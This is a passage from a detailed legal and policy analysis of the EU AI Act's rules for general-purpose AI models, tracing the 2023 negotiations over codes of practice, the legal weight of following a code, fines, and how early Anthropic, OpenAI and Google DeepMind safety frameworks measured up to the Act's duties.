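Article D listed four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and engage with the Commission to help bring about codes of practice. A separate duty to evaluate models would apply to all providers.

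Under Article E, the Commission would encourage and facilitate codes, invite all providers to take part, and approve a finished code by implementing act. A code had to identify the types of systemic risk and set out measures and procedures for managing them. Signatories would report regularly on what they had done, where appropriate against performance indicators that took account of their size. The three governments had revived the idea of codes, but much of Article E's wording closely follows Article 45 of the Digital Services Act, adopted a year earlier.

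Article E(9) went further than the Digital Services Act by giving providers that adhered to an approved code "a presumption of conformity with the obligations of this Regulation" that the code covered. A code would have had the same force as the toy safety standard EN 71-1. The Commission would have kept its enforcement powers.

A provider that did not follow an approved code had to show the Commission that it complied by other adequate means, "including adherence to relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments". This was the closest any version of the text came to naming developers' own policies. A company could have offered its safety framework to the Commission under this clause.

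However, the clause might not have covered a policy that one company writes for itself, since that is hardly self-regulation in the EU's sense. The presidency may have had in mind the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, published that autumn, which the three governments wanted to build on. The draft did not define the phrase or specify how much weight the Commission should give such an instrument, and it attached no presumption of conformity to it.

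### What changed by 6 December

The ambassadors approved the presidency's revised mandate on 1 December, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported. The last trilogue began on 6 December. A leaked draft from that date, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), shows how much the text had changed in eight days.

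| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Draft of 6 December 2023 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that puts a model in the top tier | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^25 |
| 10,000 business users | A test of its own | One factor when the Commission designates a model | One factor when the Commission designates a model |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act |
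| Following a code | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission has approved the code | A way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists | A way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists |
| Following a harmonised standard | No presumption stated | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity |
| Without a code | Other adequate means, including self- or co-regulatory instruments | Other adequate means, for the Commission's approval | Other adequate means, for the Commission's assessment |
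| If no adequate code is ready | No provision | The Commission may set rules by implementing act | The Commission may set rules by implementing act |

Most of these changes made the text stricter. The lower threshold brought more models into the top tier, and their providers now had to carry out adversarial testing and report energy consumption. But model evaluation, previously required of every provider, was now required only for the top tier. The new text also dropped the duty to help bring about codes. Instead, the AI Office would invite companies to take part.

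Codes lost the presumption of conformity, which went to harmonised standards. The reference to self- and co-regulatory instruments also disappeared, so a company relying on its own safety framework would have to argue, without support from the Act's wording, that the framework was an adequate alternative. In exchange, the Commission could give codes "general validity" across the EU by implementing act.

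The choice between implementing and delegated acts determined who would influence later changes. Member states take part in the procedure for implementing acts, so the presidency wanted to keep those wherever it could. Parliament can block a delegated act. The presidency had told the ambassadors in November that it would need to give way to Parliament in at least some cases, and the computing threshold became one of those cases.

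The December draft also described the risks that codes might cover. An explanatory passage listed dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, and models that copy themselves. Developers' frameworks covered much the same dangers, but the passage also included bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

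### The December deal

The negotiators met at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December, talked for 22 hours, and provisionally settled the rules for AI models before stopping on Thursday. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the result as close to the Commission's compromise, with codes of practice that would complement the rules rather than replace them. The negotiators spent Friday on police use of facial recognition and other security questions, and reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight.

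Parliament won on the question that had caused the breakdown. Providers of models with systemic risk would have binding duties to evaluate and adversarially test their models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Companies in breach could face fines of up to 3% of turnover, although the three governments had at first wanted no sanctions. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, called the rules for large models "binding but balanced" and listed "let developers self-regulate" among the arguments that companies had used against the Act.

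The three governments kept their codes in a lesser role and won lighter duties for model providers than Parliament had wanted in June. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the deal removed most of Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights, and left providers below the threshold with little more than transparency rules. Arthur Mensch, who runs the start-up Mistral, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis, founder of the start-up Aleph Alpha, credited "significant improvements on the finish line". The governments also got a version of the sanction-free start they had wanted, because the Commission could not fine model providers until a year after their duties began.

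Both sides could therefore claim success. Parliament secured mandatory duties for companies, but the Act contains little detail on how to fulfil them and leaves that to the codes. Parliament had wanted to keep the large developers out of the drafting but failed. The Next Web (2023) quoted a description of the deal in which industry, scientists, civil society and others develop the codes "together with the Commission".

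### What the record leaves out

The drafts show what changed, but not who asked for each change or what they gave in return. Outsiders know about these closed talks only from leaked documents, press reports and participants' statements.

The loss of the presumption of conformity is the most important gap. Parliament had a motive to remove it, since it would have given nearly the force of law to codes that developers helped write. So did anyone who wanted to protect the special status of harmonised standards. The leaked draft doesn't show who removed the presumption, because it marks changes from an earlier Commission proposal, not from the presidency's text, and doesn't attribute them to anyone.

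The negotiators may also have traded concessions across subjects. Dragoș Tudorache, who led for Parliament alongside Benifei, had said in November that foundation models, law enforcement and governance were "interlinked" and needed to be solved together. Parliament did well on models on Thursday, and the Council on law enforcement on Friday. That could reflect a trade, or two separate negotiations in which the more determined side won each time.

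### From the deal to the final text

France continued to oppose the deal after it was reached. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in Euractiv that governments tried to influence the Act's preamble during the technical work that followed, because the negotiators had already settled the operative articles. Belgium, which took over the presidency in January 2024, gave the other member states a choice between accepting the text and rejecting it. France tried to delay the vote and to gather enough opposition to win concessions or block the deal.

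The attempt failed when Germany decided to support the text. Wissing had to drop his objections because his coalition partners did not share them. Italy, which had no leading AI start-up to defend and was chairing the G7, chose not to oppose the text either. The French government was divided. The economy ministry was critical, but the culture ministry wanted the copyright rules and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for the police. On 2 February 2024 all 27 ambassadors approved the Act. France attached conditions, asking for care with trade secrets and a review of the threshold for systemic risk.

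The final Act's rules on codes differ from the leaked December draft's in two smaller ways. Under the draft, a provider that followed no approved code needed the Commission's approval for its alternative, while the Act refers only to an assessment. The draft also required codes to be ready nine months before the duties applied. The Act cut this to three months, which gave the codes' drafters more time to write them but left companies less time to adapt.

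## What following a code proves in law

Under the final AI Act, a company that follows a code of practice may use it to demonstrate compliance with its duties, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that the company complies. This is less protection than the Spanish presidency offered in its draft of 28 November 2023. Summaries of the Act often miss this difference, which limits how far a safety framework written under the code can protect the company that wrote it. In 2026 Parliament and the Council also deleted a power that could have given codes more force.

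### Proof under Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the companies that build on its model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 53(4) sets out how providers can prove they have done this.

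Under the first sentence, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". The word "may" makes the code optional, and "demonstrate" means the provider must still show that it complies. A code gives it an accepted way to do so, but the Commission can examine its case and disagree.

The second sentence gives a provider that complies with a harmonised standard "the presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. The paragraph does not give this presumption to a provider for following a code.

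The third sentence requires companies that take neither route to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". They don't need permission before they put a model on the market, but they have to be ready to defend their approach. The sentence is loosely drafted, because it refers to providers who do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a standard. Read literally, that would include a signatory that follows the code, for as long as no standard exists. The legislators presumably meant companies that do neither.

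For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, has the same rule on codes and standards for these duties. A safety framework that a company writes under the code is therefore part of its case that it complies with Article 55, but not conclusive proof.

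For now, no provider can claim the presumption of conformity, because there is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The Commission did not ask the European standards bodies to write one in the months after the first code appeared. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk AI in regulated products. If the Commission asks for a standard on models and the result is late or poor, it may write "common specifications" itself by implementing act.

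The Act also leaves unclear how a new standard would affect the code. Providers may rely on a code "until" a standard is published, with no exception for a standard that covers only part of the field. Read literally, this means that a first standard dealing only with cybersecurity would also end reliance on the code for testing and risk assessment, with nothing to replace it. A more sensible reading is that providers could no longer rely on the code only for the duties the standard covers. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office must encourage revisions of a code as standards emerge, so it would have a chance to prevent the problem.

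### The presumption that summaries add

Following the general-purpose AI code of practice does not give providers a presumption of conformity. A copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* wrongly states that if a provider follows the code, regulators will take its compliance with the Act for granted. The mistake is understandable, because toy safety rules create such a presumption and the presidency's 2023 draft would have done the same for codes.

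The first code's stated objectives, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them, include the warning that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Parliament and the Council repeated the point in recital 41 of the 2026 amendments, writing that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

Suppose the Commission suspects that a company didn't test its model rigorously enough for the ability to help build a biological weapon. If a harmonised standard had prescribed the tests and the company had run them, the Commission would have to presume that the company complied unless it could prove otherwise. If the company had followed a code instead, the Commission could accept that it had followed the code fully and still investigate whether it had actually assessed and reduced the risk.

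The gap is probably smaller in practice. The European Commission (2025) said in its July *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that, for companies adhering to an adequate code, it would focus on monitoring whether they keep to it. In addition, the Commission can fine a provider only if an infringement was intentional or negligent. A company that faithfully followed a code the Commission had found adequate would have a strong argument that any infringement was neither.

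There is a good reason to withhold the presumption of conformity from this code. A toy safety standard can set the same test for every manufacturer, such as whether a rod fits the gap beside a wheel. The code leaves each signatory to write much of its own safety framework, so two companies can both follow it while setting different thresholds. If following the code created a presumption of conformity, a company would largely be choosing the standard by which the Commission could judge it.

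### What Article 56 and recital 117 require of a code

Article 56 sets out how a code is made and what it should contain. The AI Office and the Board "shall aim to ensure" that it covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The article also lists specific issues for the code to cover, including the types and sources of systemic risk and the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing those risks. The measures must be proportionate to the risks and reflect their severity and likelihood.

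The Act's list of topics for the code does not mention a company's own safety policy. The closest item is the documentation of risk management. A Safety and Security Framework could fit under that heading, but the Act did not require the first code to use that form. The code could have set a single set of thresholds for all companies instead.

Under Article 56(4), the code should have clear objectives and contain commitments or measures, with performance indicators where appropriate. It should also take account of both the companies and the people their models affect. Under Article 56(5), signatories should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the results, with lighter expectations for smaller companies. The article phrases most of this as an aim, so a code without performance indicators, for instance, would not necessarily breach it.

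Article 56(7) lets a provider whose models pose no systemic risk sign up to a code for the Article 53 duties alone, or join the full code.

In Recital 117, which gives the purpose behind these rules, the legislators call codes "a central tool for the proper compliance" with model providers' duties and say that providers "should be able to rely" on them (quoted from the copy on ai-act-law.eu). They mention a presumption of conformity only for a harmonised standard, and only once it has been published and assessed as suitable. The recital therefore does not support reading "central" to mean that following a code is presumed sufficient.

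### When a code counted as "approved"

The third sentence of Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code, and for a time it was unclear who had to approve it. Article 56(6), in the 2024 wording that ai-act-law.eu reproduces, set out two procedures. The AI Office and the Board would assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their assessment. Separately, the Commission could "approve" a code by implementing act, giving it "general validity" throughout the EU.

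On the strict reading, only an implementing act could give the code legal effect. An April article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2025) stated that the code "will only take effect if approved by the Commission through an implementing act". The Act's wording favours this view, because the Act used the verb "approve" only for that procedure. The Commission's published answers to questions about the code had also linked approval by implementing act to using the code to demonstrate compliance.

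If that reading had been right, signatories of the first code might have had to prove their compliance by alternative means when the duties began to apply, just like companies that had refused to sign. The Commission had not adopted an implementing act by then.

On the other reading, a code was approved once the AI Office and the Board had found it adequate. The European Commission adopted this view in its guidelines eight days after the code was published. The AI Office and the Board then published their assessments on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties started to apply.

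Three arguments support the Commission's position. The first sentence of Article 53(4) allows reliance on "codes of practice within the meaning of Article 56" and does not require them to be approved. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also separates the two steps, since a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct and the Commission may afterwards give it general validity. Requiring a published finding of adequacy would also have been odd if the finding had no consequence.

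The word "approved" may be left over from the negotiations. The presidency's 2023 draft provided for approval by implementing act, and the negotiators may not have updated the wording when they removed that draft's presumption of conformity.

### General validity and its deletion in 2026

The Act never defined "general validity". The phrase suggests that a code would matter to companies that had not signed it, but how is unclear. The code might have become the only accepted basis for proving compliance, even for providers that had not signed it. That would have been a drastic step for a voluntary text, and the Commission would have needed good evidence that the code worked and that no other approach did.

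But Article 53(4) makes this interpretation hard to sustain. It lets a provider that does not adhere to an approved code show alternative adequate means of compliance. If the Commission approved a code and gave it general validity in the same implementing act, as the wording of Article 56(6) implied, providers could still use those alternatives after the act. General validity might then have meant little more than official recognition throughout the EU. The Commission never used the power, so nobody had to settle the question.

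The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity. Article 1(21) of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaces the whole of Article 56(6) of the AI Act, and the new paragraph omits that power. The European Parliament and Council confirm in recital 41 that they meant to remove it. They reasoned that the Commission should set uniform conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary, and that codes have too "limited legal effect" to need such an act. They made the same change to the codes on labelling AI-generated content.

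This reasoning is sound for the code as it stands, but less convincing about general validity. The limited effect of an ordinary code is no reason to remove a power that may have been meant to give some codes a greater effect. Deleting that power closed off one way the first code, which requires safety frameworks, might have come to apply to companies that refused to sign it.

It also largely settled the argument about approval. Under Recital 41, providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The recital cites Article 54(2) alongside Article 53(4), evidently by mistake for Article 55(2). Article 53(4) itself still contains the word "approved", but no separate approval procedure remains, so on a strict reading no code could ever be approved again. The word can therefore hardly mean anything except a finding of adequacy.

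The amendment changed the article but not Recital 117, which still contains the old sentence about general validity and can now mislead readers.

The new Article 56(6) also moves the adequacy assessment to the Commission. This does not reduce the AI Office's role, because under Article 3(47) references to the AI Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act).

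The change mainly affects the Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. Under the 2024 text, the Board made the assessment jointly with the AI Office, so it could in principle have withheld its agreement. Now it gives an opinion, which the Commission must take "utmost account" of and can depart from only for serious reasons. The Board still helps monitor whether codes achieve their objectives. Since the AI Office and the Board had already assessed the first code in 2025, the change matters mainly for revised versions and later codes.

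The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its power to fine model providers.

### The power to impose common rules

Parliament and the Council did not change the Commission's power under Article 56(9) to impose "common rules" if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.

A company can decline to sign a code, but it could not opt out of common rules, which the European Commission says in its guidelines would apply to all providers.

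Completing the code removed the first of those two grounds. The second probably survives, because the date in Article 56(9) seems to apply only to the failure to finalise a code. The Commission must also keep monitoring and evaluating codes, and it could use the power if it concluded in a later assessment that the code no longer covered the Act's duties. A company might object that the legislators intended the power only for the start of the regime. Recital 117 gives that objection some support, because it refers to a code that is missing or inadequate "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable".

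The content of common rules is also limited. As Verfassungsblog points out, the EU's Court of Justice has held that implementing acts "may neither amend nor supplement the legislative act". The Commission could specify how a company must assess systemic risk, which Article 55 already requires, but it could not add a duty with no basis in the Act, such as a licence for every training run. Signatories to a code may choose to promise more than the law requires, but the Commission could not turn every such promise into a common rule.

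### Three invented providers

Three fictional companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each put a new model with systemic risk on the EU market in autumn 2026. Alder signs all three chapters of the first code, Birch signs only the chapter on safety and security, and Cedar signs nothing. All three have the same duties under the Act, but they differ in how they can show that they have met them.

| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
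|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the authorities and for companies building on the model | Transparency chapter | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
| Copyright policy | Copyright chapter | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
| Public summary of training content | AI Office's template | AI Office's template | AI Office's template |
| Evaluation, systemic risk, serious incidents and cybersecurity | Safety and security chapter | Safety and security chapter | Other adequate means |

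Alder has the simplest task, but signing the code does not by itself prove compliance. Alder must carry out the commitments, and the Commission will check whether it does. It must also publish its training summary using the AI Office's template, which is separate from the code and compulsory for all providers.

Suppose Alder skips a round of testing it committed to. It has broken the code, but it can be fined only for breaching the Act. Alder could still try to show that it met Article 55 in some other way, perhaps with a newer and better test. Its position would be weak, because it would have to explain why it departed from the method it chose. Even if Alder keeps every commitment, a company that builds on its model can still lodge a complaint with the AI Office alleging a breach of the Act.

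Article 56 doesn't expressly provide for Birch's choice. Article 56(7) covers the reverse case, in which a provider without systemic risk leaves out the safety chapter. But the European Commission treats a provider that opts out of any chapter as losing the code's benefits "in that respect", which implies that the other chapters still count. It has since accepted a real company's signature on the same terms as Birch's.

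Birch can therefore use its Safety and Security Framework to support its case under Article 55, but it must produce its own evidence for its other obligations. Its documentation must include at least the items listed in the Act's annexes, and its copyright policy must identify and respect the wishes of rightholders who have reserved their works from data mining. It can meet these requirements without copying the code's forms.

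Cedar has to show by other means that it meets all its obligations. The Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests, for example, a "gap analysis", which compares a company's measures with those in the code.

Suppose Cedar has had a voluntary safety framework since 2024, with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. It can offer that framework as its alternative means of compliance. In a gap analysis, it would list the code's measures that its framework lacks and explain what it does instead or why each measure is unnecessary. If the framework doesn't cover loss of control over a model, for example, Cedar can't justify the gap just by saying that it never signed the code. So even a company that rejected the code can be assessed against it.

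The Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example, and Cedar may use another method. But the Commission warns that companies that haven't signed the code, like Cedar, may receive more requests for information and for access to their models for testing throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. This is reasonable, since a regulator without a familiar set of documents has to ask for more, but it makes refusing to sign burdensome, particularly for a company with a small legal team.

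### The maximum fine and what a code can take off it

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's online copy, caps a fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for providers with a turnover above €500 million.

If Alder has a turnover of €40 billion, the most it could be fined is 3% of that, or €1.2 billion. If Birch has a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so its maximum is €15 million instead, or 7.5% of its turnover. The common description of the maximum as "3% of turnover" therefore understates the risk to a smaller company.

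The Commission may fine a provider for infringing the Act or for obstructing supervision. Ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model, or failing to take a measure the Commission has requested can each lead to a fine, whether or not the company follows the code. But Cedar is likely to receive more requests, so it has more chances to get an answer wrong.

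When the European Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account the commitments a provider has made in a code. In its guidelines, the Commission says only that it "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. It also refers there to commitments a company has implemented, whereas the Act refers to commitments made.

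Neither text contains a scale for reducing fines. If the Commission would otherwise have fined Alder €300 million for assessing one risk badly, but took a quarter off because Alder had carried out the rest of the code properly, Alder would pay €225 million. The quarter is an invented figure, and the Commission could reduce the fine by more or not at all. Any reduction would apply to the fine itself and leave the €1.2 billion ceiling unchanged.

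Article 101 does not limit commitments to lowering a fine. A company that signed a commitment and knowingly broke it has shown that it understood the risk, and the Commission could use this as evidence that the infringement was intentional. But the guidelines mention commitments only as a mitigating factor, so a company fined more because it signed would have grounds to complain.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

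## How far the 2023 and 2024 frameworks met the Act's duties

When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the code of practice explaining how to meet Article 55 did not yet exist. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks that addressed some of the same duties, which made them obvious candidates for showing compliance. The first versions, all since replaced, were strongest on testing for a few extreme dangers and on protecting model weights. They contained almost nothing on reporting to a public authority, and they left out many of the risks to society that the Act covers.

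### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) published its policy on 19 September, two months before France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation". The policy dealt only with catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic saw two main ways this could happen. People could misuse a model, for instance to build weapons or attack computer systems, or a model could act and spread on its own in ways its developers never intended.

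Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, then its best model, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself.

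Only the replication threshold was numerical. Testers would give the model tasks that a human expert could finish in two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and would reach the threshold if it passed half the tasks. For biological weapons, Anthropic was still working out with outside experts what to measure.

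Anthropic promised to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods, so a better training technique raises it too. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning would therefore be tested again, after fourfold growth, at about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

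If a test gave a warning before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the next safety level, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also said it would plan its finances so it could afford a pause. It would release an ASL-3 model only after world-class experts had attacked it with its safeguards on and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

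### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* came out on 18 December 2023, nine days after the political deal on the AI Act. It covered cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy, with risk in each category rated low, medium, high or critical.

OpenAI's thresholds were more detailed than Anthropic's. A model was a "medium" risk if it gave experts meaningful help in making a known weapon, "high" if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, and "critical" if it gave such help to anyone at all. The persuasion thresholds were harder to apply. A model was a "high" risk if it could produce content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a phrase OpenAI did not define.

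OpenAI would score each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. It planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Some tests would use versions tuned for a particular misuse, because a model's trained refusals can hide what it can do. Much of this was still only planned. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and its sample scorecard had "X%" in place of results.

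OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, could stop a model. A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, but the leadership appointed its members and could decide without it. The board of directors could overrule the leadership.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024, days before the Council's final vote on the Act. The policy was the shortest of the three and the most tentative. It set seven "critical capability levels" in four areas: autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research. One level was a model's ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another was its ability to acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The policy did not cover chemical,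 radiological and nuclear weapons or the danger of AI systems acting against people of their own accord, which Google DeepMind left for possible inclusion later.

The company was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted the tests to give warning at least one sixfold increase before a model reached a critical level. Because this minimum warning equalled the interval between tests, a model could, in the worst case, reach the critical level just as the next test fell due.

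If a model triggered a warning before its safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The framework did not specify who would choose between these options. Google DeepMind hoped to have the whole framework working by early 2025. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to compare the framework with the Anthropic and OpenAI policies.

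### The frameworks against Articles 55 and 56

The table compares the first version of each framework with the four duties in Article 55(1) and the topics that Article 56(2) lists for a code.

| The Act | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty:** evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Tests at each fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months; expert attacks before an ASL-3 release | Tests throughout training and at each doubling, on versions tuned for misuse | Aim of tests at each sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning |
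| **Duty:** assess and mitigate systemic risks | Safeguards set in advance for ASL-2 and ASL-3 | Limits on release and development according to risk score | A range of safeguards; a response plan once a model triggers a warning |
| **Duty:** report serious incidents to the AI Office | No; disclosure to other developers from ASL-3 | No; reports to leadership and board | No; "exploring" whether to alert outside bodies |
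| **Duty:** protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Detailed measures, including building security | Tighter security from "high" risk, with few details | Five security levels, not yet matched to capability levels |
| **Code topic:** keeping model documentation up to date | A model card for each significant new model | A regularly updated risk scorecard | Nothing specific |
| **Code topic:** detail in the summary of training content | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
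| **Code topic:** types and sources of systemic risk | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus persuasion | Biological threats, cyberattacks, autonomy, AI research |
| **Code topic:** procedures for managing risk, and their documentation | Responsible officer; quarterly reports to the board | Advisory group; monthly reports; leadership decides | Outline of steps, with no named decision-maker |

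The companies came closest to meeting the Act's duties on evaluation, but their practices still differed widely. A developer training a model with sixteen times the effective compute of the last one it tested would test the new model about four times on OpenAI's schedule, twice on Anthropic's and once on Google DeepMind's, not counting the three-monthly checks.

The frameworks went further than the Act in one respect. Anthropic and OpenAI each described conditions under which they would pause training, whereas Article 55 sets none. It is unclear how far the Act applies during training. Article 2(8), in the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development". Once a model is on the market, the AI Office can presumably ask how its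 provider handled risks that arose during training, but the text doesn't clearly let it intervene before then.

### How company practice could enter a code

The drafters of a code had good reason to consult developers' own frameworks, because Article 55(1)(a) of the Act requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". In 2024 there was no standard way to test whether a model could help build a weapon or copy itself, and Anthropic described the design of such tests as "still a nascent area of research". The state of the art was largely what the leading developers and a few outside specialists were doing.

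A small circle of organisations shaped the frameworks. Anthropic drew up its policy with advice from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The group, by then called METR, also contributed expertise to Google DeepMind's framework and later compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Agreement between two frameworks was therefore not necessarily independent evidence that the approach was right.

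According to Recital 116, codes should themselves reflect the state of the art. Under Article 56(1), the AI Office must also encourage codes "taking into account international approaches". At the time of the December 2023 deal, the main candidate was the G7's code of conduct, published that October under its Hiroshima process. It is a voluntary list of actions for developers of advanced AI, including managing risks throughout a model's life, sharing information about incidents, investing in security and publishing a risk management policy. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Act itself as inspired by the Hiroshima code and connects that code to the wording of Article 56(1).

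The Hiroshima code gave EU drafters an internationally agreed list of subjects but little detail on how to deal with them, and companies' later reports under the code did not add much. An OECD analysis of 20 participating organisations, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls worked in practice.

The second international text was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that Google DeepMind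 had released its framework the week before the Seoul summit and planned to discuss it there. OpenAI's progress report for Paris, *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), cited the limits on development in the company's Preparedness Framework.

Parliament approved the Act two months before the Seoul summit, so its members can't have had these commitments in mind, but Article 56(1) has no cut-off date. Before the summit, only a few American and British laboratories had chosen to write safety frameworks. Once companies from several continents had promised to do so at a meeting of governments, the AI Office could reasonably count the frameworks as an international approach. This is somewhat circular, because the companies at Seoul promised to do what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing. The phrase "taking into account" is also weak, so the drafters could use the frameworks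 as a model without having to accept any particular threshold.

### What the frameworks left out

The Act's definition of systemic risk (reproduced alongside Article 55 on artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on "the society as a whole". Anthropic's policy excluded misinformation, bias and indirect effects on society, which the company said it worked on elsewhere. Google DeepMind set no capability level for them. OpenAI's persuasion category, with its concern for elections, came closest to the Act's definition, but the company later dropped it. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now handles persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. A model that gave women worse career advice in thousands of products could harm fundamental rights across the EU without coming near any of the 2023 or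 2024 thresholds.

The Act also requires companies to respond to much smaller harms. Under Article 3(49), a single death can make a malfunction a "serious incident", as can serious damage to property or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Anthropic's definition of catastrophe started at around a thousand deaths. A company could keep every promise in its framework and still have many incidents to report under the Act.

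Under the Act, a provider must inform the AI Office of a serious incident "without undue delay". It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold for systemic risk. None of the three companies promised to make such reports to a public authority. Anthropic said it would share information about incidents and vulnerabilities with other developers once it had ASL-3 models, and would work with law enforcement or national security authorities on the worst cases of misuse. OpenAI's monthly reports went to its advisory group, leadership and board. A regulator relying on the frameworks alone might not have heard of a dangerous model until the company announced it.

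The companies made few firm promises of outside checks. OpenAI said independent auditors would review its evaluations, but left the timing to its advisory group, leadership or board. One of its worked examples added the caveat "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". Anthropic mentioned external audits only in an early sketch of what ASL-4 might involve, and Google DeepMind said it would explore how to involve third parties. The Act doesn't require independent audits either, but the AI Office's powers mean a company no longer decides alone whether it has done enough.

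All three companies could amend their frameworks, though Anthropic set itself the strictest procedure. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, and Anthropic would publish the new text before applying it. It still reserved the right to loosen its rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building ever more powerful AI. OpenAI's leadership could change its framework unless the board objected, and Google DeepMind expected its own to "evolve substantially". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that April, was already version 3.1.

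### Whether to build a code on company practice

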